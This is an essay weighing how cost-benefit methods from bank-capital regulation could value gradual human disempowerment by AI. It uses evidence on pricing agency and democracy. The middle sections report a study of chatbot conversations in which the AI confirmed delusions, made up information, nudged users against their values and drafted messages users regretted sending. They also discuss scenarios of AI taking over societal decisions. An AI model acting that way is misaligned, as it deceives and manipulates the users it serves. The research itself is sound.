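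The Bank also estimated that its reforms could let banks lend up to £175 billion more. As Business Quarter notes, banks could instead pay the freed capital to shareholders, who received £9.2 billion from the major UK banks in the third quarter of 2026. In its July paper, the Bank had found no evidence that banks were holding back loans to protect their capital. It expected any effect on the economy to come mainly through slightly cheaper borrowing, so the £175 billion should not be counted as a gain in output against the cost of more frequent crises.

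### Does capital prevent crises or make them milder?

Nearly all the benefit in the 2010 formula comes from making crises less frequent, but *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter, Schularick and colleagues, 2021) casts doubt on whether more capital does that. It uses bank balance sheets from 17 rich countries going back to 1870. Over that time, capital fell from about 30% of banks' assets to less than 10%. It found no sign that countries with better-capitalised banks had fewer crises, and rapid growth in lending was a better warning sign. But economies whose banks had more capital recovered faster after a crisis, because those banks could resume lending sooner.

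The Basel Committee had assumed the opposite on both points: that capital makes crises rarer and leaves their severity unchanged. If the historical result is right, the formula needs a different first line:

benefit = annual probability of a crisis × fall in the output lost per crisis

With a crisis probability of 4.5% a year, an extra point of capital that costs 0.09% of GDP pays for itself if it reduces the loss from a crisis by 2% of a year's GDP, for example from 63% to 61%. That is a small reduction, so the case for some extra capital may well hold, but the rest of the 2010 results would not. The net benefit peaked at a capital ratio of 13% because of how quickly crises became rarer in the models, and the historical data don't support that pattern.

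Capital may still help prevent crises, despite this finding. Investors and regulators tend to demand more capital from banks they consider risky, which could hide a protective effect. The study also measured capital against total assets, since risk weights did not exist for most of the period, and much of its data comes from before deposit insurance and modern supervision. The statistical models of 2010 covered only the years since 1980, when conditions were more like today's but crises were few. Neither data set can establish what happens when regulators force every bank to hold more capital at once.

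### What decided the 2010 rules

The Basel Committee stated that its 2010 cost-benefit report should not be read as indicating a calibration, or choice of the actual numbers. A separate working group analyzed the calibration using a "top-down" approach, which started from the overall level of capital in the banking system. That work was one of several inputs to the decision, according to the Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010).

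Banks must have common equity of at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%, or 7% in total, according to the BIS's *Calibration of the Capital Framework*. National regulators can also require a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5%. *Using Crisis Losses to Calibrate a Regulatory Capital Buffer*, a 2011 post from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the Committee set the size of the first buffer by looking at how much banks had lost in the recent crisis and in earlier ones. A bank that starts at 7% and loses 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets still has 4.5%, so it can go on operating.

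This method estimates how much capital a bank needs to survive a bad crisis. It doesn't compare the benefit of the last percentage point of capital with its costs, such as more expensive credit. Engineers use much the same approach when they build a bridge to withstand the worst flood on record.

The two methods also gave different answers. The 7% in the rules is well below the best ratios in the cost-benefit report, which are 13% in the main case and 10% if the damage from crises is temporary. The new definition of capital makes the 7% stricter than it looks. Large banks had to add 1.3 points to reach it, and adding the same amount to the 7% average in the cost-benefit report gives a little over 8% on the older measure. This conversion is rough because the two averages cover different banks, but the basic requirement still falls short of 10%. Surcharges later brought the largest international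 banks closer to that figure.

The cost-benefit report therefore supported tougher capital rules but did not determine how tough they would be. Its estimates were consistent with a much tougher rule than the one regulators adopted. Regulators had to find requirements that central bankers and supervisors from 27 countries would all accept, including some whose banks were far from meeting them.

### The American proposals

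In July 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed new risk rules that would have raised common equity requirements for large banking groups by about 16% in total. An increase of that size would take a 10% requirement to about 11.6%. The agencies expected lending to fall slightly and judged that a safer banking system would more than make up for it, but they did not publish an estimate of the net benefit comparable with the Basel Committee's.

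One of the banks' main complaints about the proposal was its thin economic analysis. In October 2023, three months after proposing the rule, the Federal Reserve began collecting more data from the affected banks to measure the rule's effects. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, outlined a revision that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by only 9%, but the agencies never adopted it.

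In March 2026 US regulators proposed a replacement that would lower requirements for large banks. Policy had reversed direction in less than three years. The officials in charge had changed, but research on the best capital ratio had not reversed. Barr had argued in 2022 that US requirements were near the low end of the range that most research supported, and that this was a reason to consider raising them. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal. The Bank of England made a similar observation about its own benchmark in 2025, but lowered it. The range of estimates is wide enough that officials can raise or lower requirements and remain inside it.

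### Can anyone do this analysis for finance?

Some legal scholars and economists think regulators should stop presenting such figures as if they were measurements. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, the law professor John Coates (2015) examined six financial rules, including the Basel capital requirements. He concluded that nobody could yet produce precise and reliable numbers for them and that the available figures were closer to guesses. Coates still wanted regulators to consider costs and benefits, but to describe them in words and use expert judgement, since a false number can mislead people more than an honest description can.

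Jeffrey Gordon (2014), in *The Empty Call for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Financial Regulation*, raised a deeper problem. The financial system is built out of legal rules, so a major new rule changes the system that the old data described, whereas a limit on air pollution does not change how lungs work. Risk weights, for example, give banks a reason to move into assets with low weights, and the Bank of England thinks this may account for some of the fall in British banks' average weights since 2016. An estimate of a capital ratio's effects can therefore go out of date because regulators have acted on it.

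The economist John Cochrane (2014), in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, shared much of this doubt, though he worried more about excessive regulation than Coates or Gordon did. He did not expect that a legal duty to quantify costs and benefits would prevent it. The largest effects of a financial rule, such as how it changes competition or encourages banks to count on rescues, are among the hardest to quantify.

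Eric Posner and Glen Weyl (2015) replied in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* that regulators have to pick some capital ratio, and that a regulator who declines to calculate is still trading costs against benefits, only less openly. They also thought finance should be easier than many other fields because most of its effects are already measured in money, while environmental regulators have to put a value on lives and clean air. Early environmental estimates were crude too, and improved once governments began to demand them.

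The record on bank capital partly supports each side. The 2010 calculation could show that a ratio of 7% was too low under almost any plausible assumptions, and expert judgement alone had not prevented banks from reaching that point. Posner and Weyl are right that this was worth knowing. Greater demand for estimates has since produced more of them, but after 15 years of further research they still differ too much to guide a choice between 10% and 20%, even though the question has plentiful data and a common unit of measurement.

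### What the bank calculation left out

Even in finance, where Posner and Weyl thought prices were easiest to find, the calculation covered only lost output. Crises also do other harm, some of it political. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, the vote share of far-right parties rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% of the vote to 13%. Governments' majorities shrank and parliaments became more divided, which made it harder to pass laws when the economy needed attention.

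The researchers did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that began outside the financial system. This suggests that lost income is not the whole explanation. Voters may be angrier about a crisis they blame on bankers and politicians, especially if the government rescues the banks. The effects mostly faded within about ten years, though changes a government makes to laws and institutions in that time can last longer.

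The calculation already includes some of this harm. If a divided parliament delays a recovery, the delay lowers GDP and so adds to the estimated cost of the crisis. Adding a separate sum for political paralysis would count that part twice. The 63% figure leaves out harm that does not reduce output, such as when members of a minority lose rights or live in fear after an election. There is no agreed way to value such harm, and the Basel Committee did not try to.

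Health is different, because governments do put a monetary value on deaths in other areas of policy. But it is hard to work out how a crisis affects health. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014), in *Economic Suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America*, estimated that the downturn after 2008 led to at least 10,000 additional suicides. Yet Finkelstein, Notowidigdo, Schilbach and colleagues found in *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024) that overall death rates in the United States fell most where unemployment rose most. They estimated that the recession lowered the death rate by 2.3%, partly because less economic activity meant cleaner air. An analyst who counted only suicides would therefore overstate the harm to health, since counting all deaths might show a benefit.

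Regulators could leave out political harm in 2010 without weakening their main conclusion. Lost output alone justified the first few percentage points of capital, and counting political harm would only have strengthened the case. Counting it could have changed the answer at capital ratios of 13% or 14%, where the costs and benefits the Committee did count were nearly equal.

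## What happens when the same calculation is applied to disempowerment?

The Basel Committee's formula uses four numbers: the annual probability of a crisis, the output lost in a crisis, how much the rule lowers that probability, and the output lost to the rule itself. A government applying the formula to disempowerment would need the same four numbers for a rule such as requiring a human official to make the final decision on every benefit claim.

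| Term | Bank capital in 2010 | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 3.6% to 5.2%, from 24 or 34 past crises | No past cases to count |
| Loss if it happens | 19% to 158% of a year's GDP | No agreed price or unit |
| Effect of the rule on the probability | A fall of 1.6 percentage points for the first extra point of capital, averaged over six models | No measurements |
| Yearly cost of the rule | 0.09% of GDP for each point of capital | Wages, delays and lost productivity, which economists could estimate |

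The government could make a reasonable estimate of the cost, since it knows what officials earn and could time how long they take over each claim. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI will often sacrifice something valuable. They also expect companies to try harder to get round a limit the more it costs them, which would make costly rules less effective. But an assessment that filled in only the last row would show a cost and no benefit, so every such rule would fail it.

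### Three separate gaps

A missing price, a missing frequency and an unmeasured effect are different problems, and a harm can have one without the others. The riverside path had no market price, but the town knew for certain that the flood wall would close it. Governments have standard values for the deaths a nuclear war would cause, but no series of past nuclear wars to show how often one happens. Police may know how often burglaries happen and what they cost without knowing whether brighter street lights prevent them.

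The closest AI counterpart to the bank formula has a price but lacks the other two numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what a country should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The simplest version multiplies three numbers:

spending = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP a year

The 180 comes from US federal agencies, which value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The 1% is Jones's benchmark for the risk over two decades. It is well below the median answers of 5% and 10% in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, but those answers are opinions, not a record of past events. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its level, which Jones considers plausible but does not derive from data. In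 a fuller version of the model, with different assumptions about effectiveness, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP.

Death is the only loss in this model. If AI left everyone alive and comfortable but powerless, the loss would be zero and so would the recommended spending.

Frequency is also harder to define for disempowerment, because a slow loss of influence has no clear date, unlike a banking crisis. An annual probability means little until someone decides how much influence people have to lose before it counts, and Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, permanent disempowerment would be an event, like a crisis, but people might recognise it only when it was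 too late to act.

A government could avoid the problem by comparing two paths, one with the rule and one without it:

benefit = sum over all years of (influence with the rule − influence without it) × value of a unit of influence

This version requires a forecast of both paths, a scale for measuring influence, and a price for each unit on that scale, but it doesn't require a date or a threshold.

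### Why output gives the wrong answer

In the bank calculation, output was an incomplete measure that pointed in the right direction. For disempowerment it can point in the wrong one.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of their scenario relative disempowerment. People lose influence but share in rapid GDP growth through investments or payments from the state. Government may improve too, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count these gains as benefits but have no entry for the lost influence.

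Suppose a country that produces £1,000 billion a year lets AI systems decide what to build, which companies win public contracts and how to spend tax revenue. The systems do this better than officials did, and output rises permanently by 2%, or £20 billion a year. People still vote, but their votes no longer affect how the country uses what it produces.

At the Basel Committee's discount rate, a permanent gain of 2% is worth 42% of one year's GDP, so the calculation counts handing over these decisions as a loss of −42%. If a rule cuts the annual chance of a handover from 5% to 4%, its benefit is 1% × −42%, or −0.42% of GDP a year. If a stricter rule cuts the chance to 3%, its benefit is −0.84%. The stricter rule scores worse because it prevents more handovers, even before subtracting the cost of running it.

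The handover might still be a good decision. Some citizens would gladly give up their say for better hospitals and higher incomes. But the calculation values their say at zero, so it would favour the handover even if output rose by only £1 million, and it can't show whether £20 billion is enough.

Output also doesn't measure who chose what the country produces. GDP is the same whether £30 billion goes into computing centres chosen by AI systems or hospitals that voters would have chosen. It could still be growing in the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where almost all economic activity serves the operation of AI systems. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a similar argument about productivity. Measured productivity could be very high whether an economy uses its technical abilities to shorten working hours and improve health or to concentrate ownership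 and weaken workers' bargaining power.

Replacing GDP with household consumption would solve part of the problem, because it would reveal an economy that produced a great deal for machines and little for people, including one where people could no longer afford necessities. It would not reveal relative disempowerment, because consumption rises there too. Surveys of how satisfied people are would show a loss if voters disliked the computing centres. But if the AI systems spent the money exactly as voters wished, satisfaction would not fall, even though voters would still be unable to change the spending when they next disagreed with it.

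### Measuring influence without money

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tries to measure influence directly, on a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence. The scale is conceptual, and placing a country on it requires judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A single score also doesn't show how a society divides influence among its members, so a country where a few people decided everything might score the same as one where everybody had a modest say.

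*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more detailed index for culture. It includes the share of people's attention that goes to AI-made content, the share of recommendations overseen by someone with real power to override them, and the time people spend with each other compared with AI. A designated body would decide how much each area of culture counts. Suppose AI makes 60% of the music people listen to and 20% of the news they read. The AI share is 40% if the two count equally, but 28% if news counts four times as much as music. This difference comes entirely from a judgement about how much each area matters.

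More mathematical measures have a related weakness, as *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explains in a comparison of several. One scores people's power by how well they could expect to do, averaged over many possible goals. A person who received a generous income whatever they did would score highly while controlling nothing, which is close to relative disempowerment. Another measures how much a person's actions change what happens next, whether or not they care about the changes. Someone who could repaint their room in a thousand colours but could not leave it might score well.

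### What happens in real conversations

The largest set of measurements concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

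They looked for three ways a conversation with a chatbot could disempower someone. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might wrongly convince the person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, against their own values. Or it might write them a letter to the planners that doesn't express what they think.

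A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The risk of false belief, for example, was severe if the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information. This was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were less common, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

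The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent messages it had written in ways that did not fit their values, and they often regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could find a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

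Rates of potential harm differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use. Someone asking whether to leave a partner therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rates suggest. Requests for personal guidance like this one made up about 6% of the million conversations sampled in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

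The researchers warn against treating these rates as precise. The AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. The initial filter missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The data cover one company's chatbot during one week, and they treat each conversation separately rather than following people over time.

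In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The chatbot or its users may have changed, or the increase may only reflect a change in who chose to leave ratings.

### What the count could add to the formula

The count gives the frequency of harms like these. If Claude's rate of 0.018% applies to other chatbots, 100 million conversations a day would mean 18,000 people a day acting against their own values on a chatbot's advice.

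The same method could also measure a rule's effect. Suppose a regulator required chatbots to ask users what they themselves thought before advising them on a relationship. Researchers could rate conversations from before and after the change, and if the rate halved, the rule would be preventing 9,000 cases a day. Sharma and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on 360 artificial prompts. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a model trained to predict people's preferences to select the best. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, which suggests that training chatbots to please users would not by itself solve the problem.

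The Basel Committee could work from the accounts of more than 6,000 banks, but a regulator studying disempowerment would need records of users' conversations, which AI companies hold. In spring 2026, Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each, after its legal and privacy teams had reviewed the plans. Other companies would have to provide comparable data before a regulator could estimate an industry-wide rate.

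The count also lacks a comparison with life without chatbots. Friends give bad advice and encourage false beliefs too, and some users would have sent messages they regretted even without a chatbot. The Basel Committee compared economies with and without tighter capital rules, but this study only has data from a world with AI.

The count doesn't include a price either. Surveys or experiments might provide one, but the easiest evidence to get, users' own ratings, is misleading. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when people had acted against their values, perhaps because they had noticed doing so. A price based on immediate satisfaction would therefore record some of the harm as a benefit, as GDP does.

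The count is even less informative about democratic responsiveness. Sharma and colleagues define empowerment within a person's circumstances, so a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. By this definition, the rate of disempowerment could be zero in a country whose citizens all understood that their government no longer responded to them. The researchers describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and more structural than what they measured.

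### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment are unlikely to unfold as described because they include the forces that speed up the loss of human influence but omit most of those that would slow it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

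If Jedlička is right, the numbers in the formula change. Suppose the chance of disempowerment over some period would be 10% if people did nothing, but public resistance alone would reduce it to 2%. A rule that lowers it further to 1% should get credit for one percentage point, not nine. Resistance would also make output a somewhat better measure, because strikes and unrest reduce GDP.

The best reply is that resistance worked in the past partly because employers and governments needed the people resisting. A strike does little to a company that can replace its workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that revolts could fail against a government with automated police and surveillance. People may also have less reason to resist if their incomes are rising. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments would keep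 responding to visible emergencies while neglecting the slow loss of influence.

This reply is weaker for the years before AI can replace most people, when strikes and votes are still effective. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which could redirect or stop its development. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will notice the danger and act while they still can. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment anyway, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

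Neither side has data that would turn its view into a probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. A reader persuaded by Jedlička might choose 0.1%. Even if everyone agreed on a price for the loss, these two figures would give expected harms that differ by a factor of 500. By comparison, the 2010 estimates of how much the first extra percentage point of bank capital reduced the chance of a crisis varied by a factor of less than six.

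Researchers first need evidence that the mechanism behind the loss of collective influence is real, because a price would settle little without it. If AI does spread unevenly, as Jedlička expects, they could compare countries that hand more decisions to AI with countries that hand over fewer, much as economists compared countries with and without banking crises. By contrast, researchers can already count harm to individual chatbot users, but they lack a price for it.

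## Can agency and democratic responsiveness be given a monetary value?

Researchers have put prices on agency and democracy, but always for a sudden and complete loss, not the gradual one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They price agency through laboratory experiments in which people give up real money to keep a decision for themselves. They price democracy mostly through surveys in which people choose between imaginary countries, some with elections and some without. They also value democracy less directly, by testing whether it makes countries richer and whether it makes their citizens more satisfied.

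### What people pay to keep a decision

Agency is hard to price separately because people usually value the right to make a decision for the result it gets them. A driver who insists on choosing the route, for example, may know a shortcut. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes an experiment in Zurich that separates the value of making a decision from the value of its result.

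Each of 69 participants, the "principals", had a project that paid out more if it succeeded. A principal could run the project herself or hand it to another participant, the "agent". Whoever ran it chose between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent, and also chose an effort level, a number from 0 to 100 that set the percentage chance of success. Higher numbers cost more. Without knowing how much effort the agent intended, the principal had to name the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand the project over.

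In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's, while failure paid her 100. A principal who cared only about her average payoff would choose an effort of 60, at a cost of 36 points, and expect to earn 136. She would expect the same from an agent who put in an effort of 40, so she should hand the project to anyone willing to do at least that. If she instead demands 55, her expected payoff from an agent who just meets that demand is 149.5 points, so she is treating 136 points with control as equal to 149.5 without it.

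That gap of 13.5 points might only reflect her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings. To rule this out, the researchers turned each principal's choices into two lotteries, one with the odds and payoffs of running the project herself and the other with those of handing it over at her minimum effort. Later in the session, they asked for the smallest certain payment she would take in place of each lottery, without telling her where the lotteries came from. If control had no value of its own, she would have valued the two equally. On average, principals valued the handing-over lottery 16.7% more, which means they had been giving up that much to stay in charge.

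About 83% of the principals put a positive value on control. The premium appeared in all ten games, including two in which both versions of the project paid the same and the agent had no reason to pick the wrong one. Doubling the payoffs roughly doubled the premium, from about 1 Swiss franc to about 2.

The premium is 7.1% if the lotteries are compared by their average payoffs instead of by what principals said they were worth. Both figures measure willingness to accept, since the principal already had the right to decide.

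### Why people want control

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. The agent was either a person, as in Zurich, a computer program, or a program paired with a person who received the agent's earnings but had no say in the decisions. Principals in both countries again gave up money to keep control. They did so even when the agent was only a program, so they can't have been paying only for power over another person or independence from one, and neither motive had a significant effect. The researchers concluded that people were paying for self-reliance, the chance to carry out their own decisions.

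Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, reached a different conclusion from an auction in Cologne with 244 participants. One player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card that would determine both players' earnings. If the bid failed, the other player picked a card to suit themselves, which gave the bidder the better payoff only half the time. In one version, a winning bidder found just one card in the box, always a good one, so winning gave the bidder no choice and only stopped the other player from choosing.

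The median bid in this version was 50 points, compared with 40 in the others, although players should have bid less if they were paying for the freedom to choose. After allowing for each player's dislike of risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that players mainly paid to stop someone else interfering with their earnings. They found no evidence that players paid for power, and no conclusive evidence that players paid for freedom.

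The Cologne estimate also depends heavily on the statistical model. In a game with payoffs of 100 or 0 points, losing control of the decision was as bad for a typical player as losing 35 points under one model. Under a second model, which allowed people's preferences to differ, it was as bad as losing 10 to 12 points.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest why the two results conflict. Their participants had already made a decision and wanted it carried out, which may have displaced any dislike of interference. The bidders in Cologne did not yet know which card they would want.

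The difference matters for AI because people who mainly dislike interference by other people may not mind much when software decides for them, whereas people who want to carry out their own decisions lose as much to software as to a person. The French and Japanese results favour the second explanation, but the program in that experiment chose its effort at random. Participants who refused to hand it a decision might have felt differently about an AI system that decided better than they could.

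### From a laboratory stake to a life

A government might be tempted to value agency by applying the 16.7% premium to people's incomes. It would then value the loss of control over working life at about £5,000 a year for someone who earns £30,000.

This goes far beyond the evidence. The largest payoff in any of the Zurich games was about 34 Swiss francs, so the finding that the premium grows with the stakes was tested only with small sums. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) reports a further experiment in which the value of control depended on the stakes, the amount of risk and whether people stood to gain or lose money. There may be no single percentage that applies to a job, a medical decision and a lottery.

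Multiplying the premium also assumes that every decision a person loses matters as much as the first. Most people gladly leave some decisions to a doctor or an accountant, and 16% of the Zurich principals preferred, on average, to give control away. Someone who makes almost no decisions might care far more about keeping the last few. Principals in the experiment also set their own terms for handing over a project and got control back in the next game, while a person who had lost agency to AI might not be able to do either.

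The participants were mostly students. *Freedom counts* (2025), a wider survey by Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as outside observers. An overwhelming majority valued freedom in itself. The preference for having choices therefore isn't peculiar to European students, but the survey did not estimate its monetary value.

The laboratory premium also doesn't fit the chatbot users who sent messages they later felt were not their own. They thought they were deciding for themselves, whereas a principal in Zurich knew she was giving up a decision and could name her terms. The experiments don't measure what people would pay to avoid having their judgement distorted, and that distortion may be a worse loss than openly handing a decision to someone else.

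### How a survey puts a price on elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States for *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023). Respondents saw seven pairs of imaginary countries, and for each pair they chose the country they preferred and rated both from 0 to 10. The descriptions covered whether there were free elections, the respondent's own income, the country's average income, public health care, inequality, and whether people got ahead through effort or connections.

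The researchers varied each feature at random. Countries with elections were therefore no richer or more equal, on average, than countries without them, and any difference in how much people liked them must have come from the elections. The same was true of the respondent's own income. Dividing one effect by the other gives a price:

price of elections = effect of elections on choices ÷ effect of one average income on choices

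*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a later survey by the same researchers, gives American figures that show the method most clearly. Elections raised the chance that a respondent would choose a country by 26.2 percentage points. Extra personal income equal to the national average raised it by 21.0 points. The price of elections is therefore 26.2 ÷ 21.0, or 125% of average income, which was about $7,500 a month.

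In the 2023 study, which used ratings instead of choices, the price was 168% of average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. French respondents valued public health care almost as highly, at 200%, but Americans valued it at 54%.

The later survey covered eight countries and added personal safety, measured by how often people were afraid to walk alone in their neighbourhood at night. The table gives the prices based on respondents' choices. The samples in China and India were urban.

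| Country | Price of free elections (% of average income) | Price of feeling safe on 10 more days in every 100 (% of average income) |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 196 | 20 |
| United States | 125 | 27 |
| Mexico | 104 | 20 |
| South Africa | 96 | 16 |
| Philippines | 78 | 17 |
| India | 58 | 25 |
| Singapore | 43 | 29 |
| China | 26 | 18 |

The highest price for safety is less than twice the lowest, whereas the price of elections is more than seven times as high in Argentina as in China. The researchers also estimated separate values for each respondent. Country accounted for 54% of the explained variation in the value of elections, about 30% for safety and 28% for income.

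Researchers call these prices willingness to pay, but the higher ones only make sense as compensation, because an American on an average income could not give up 125% of it. Even as compensation, they are rough averages. Extra income matters less to people who already have plenty, so respondents with above-average hypothetical incomes needed two to four times as much money to give up elections as those with below-average incomes. Raising income beyond about twice the national average hardly improved a country's rating, so there may be no salary that would compensate some people for losing elections.

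The differences between countries make these figures harder to use for assessing a gradual loss. Chinese respondents may value elections less because they have lived without them, or because of beliefs and traditions that would persist even with elections. Some may also have been wary of praising elections in a survey. Adserà and colleagues did not design their study to distinguish these explanations. But if experience is the reason, people who slowly lost influence over their government would also come to put a lower price on it, and the harm would appear smaller in an assessment made late in the process than in one made at the start.

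### How far to trust hypothetical answers

None of these respondents received the income or lost the vote. Economists have argued for decades about whether people's answers to such questions reveal what they would actually give up. In the best-known warning, Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s what they would pay to stop birds dying in oil-filled ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to be expressing general support for protecting birds, with little regard for how many they would save.

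A similar problem could affect estimates of the monetary value of elections. Someone who always picks the country with elections may be expressing loyalty to democracy, and would then give much the same answer for a small loss of democracy as for a large one. The surveys can't show whether this happens, because their imaginary countries either have free elections or don't.

There are still good reasons to take the answers seriously. Because elections are only one item in a list, respondents feel less pressure to give a respectable answer than if they were asked directly whether they support democracy. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) also checked this kind of survey against real behaviour. Some Swiss towns used to decide by secret ballot which immigrants could become citizens. When the researchers showed Swiss voters pairs of imaginary applicants, the characteristics that mattered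 in the survey closely matched those that had mattered in the ballots. This check was possible because the survey copied a choice that voters had really faced. Nobody has had to choose between a salary and a country's elections in this way, so there is no similar check on the price of democracy.

The surveys of elections also disagree with each other. When the same researchers surveyed the United States again, the price based on ratings fell from 219% of average income to roughly 100%. The questions had changed, and American opinion may have changed too. The first survey offered personal incomes from 80% to 125% of the national average, so the 219% price was almost five times the largest difference a respondent could see, which was 45% of average income. The second survey offered a much wider range of incomes and added safety as another consideration.

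Even the number of questions can affect the results. In the first pair of countries they saw, respondents in India were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a country if it had elections, but the average effect across all eight pairs was only 10 points. Respondents may have become more thoughtful with practice, or more tired.

Evidence about how people choose politicians also suggests that the prices are too high. Adserà and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which some voters support politicians who undermine democracy in exchange for policies they want. A voter who accepts damage to democracy in return for a tax cut does not seem to value democracy at twice the average income. But those voters may not see the damage as a threat to elections themselves, and much of this research also relies on hypothetical choices.

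The surveys are therefore more useful for comparing values than for putting a monetary amount on them. Americans clearly value free elections more than public health care, since both appeared in the same list and the gap is large. But the estimates for elections, 100% and 219% of average income, depend too much on how the questions were designed for a government to use either in an assessment.

### Does democracy pay for itself?

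One way to avoid hypothetical questions is to measure democracy's effect on output, the unit used in the bank calculation. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Dictatorships often fall during economic slumps, and some recovery would follow even without democracy, so they controlled for each country's GDP in the years before the change. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run, partly through more investment and schooling and better health.

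Critics doubt that this adjustment is enough. Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016) asked 165 country experts why each country had become a democracy. When they looked only at transitions that the experts did not attribute to economic trouble, they found no effect on growth. The study relies on the experts' judgements and on fewer transitions, so it doesn't prove that the effect is zero. But it makes the 20% figure much less secure than its precision implies.

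Even if the figure is right, it may not apply to a country run largely by AI. Democracies may grow faster because their governments educate people and keep them healthy, which makes workers more productive. If AI did most of the work, that benefit might shrink just as citizens were losing their influence. Anyone who valued democracy by its effect on growth would then conclude that it had become less worth protecting.

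The growth effect also leaves out any value that people place on having a say. A government could in principle add the growth effect to the survey price, though both figures are very uncertain. This would not count the same benefit twice, because respondents were told their income separately and did not have to guess whether democracy would make them richer.

### Are people with more say more satisfied?

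Another approach is to compare people's life satisfaction under different political systems. Switzerland is useful for this because its cantons, or regions, differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) used a survey of more than 6,000 Swiss residents and found that people were more satisfied in cantons with stronger direct democracy, after allowing for income, employment and other circumstances.

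Frey and Stutzer also compared citizens with foreign residents to find out whether people valued taking part or just liked the results. Both groups live with the same local policies, but foreigners generally can't vote on them. Foreigners gained less from living in a more democratic canton, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from having a say. This community-level benefit is close to what the Zurich experiment measured.

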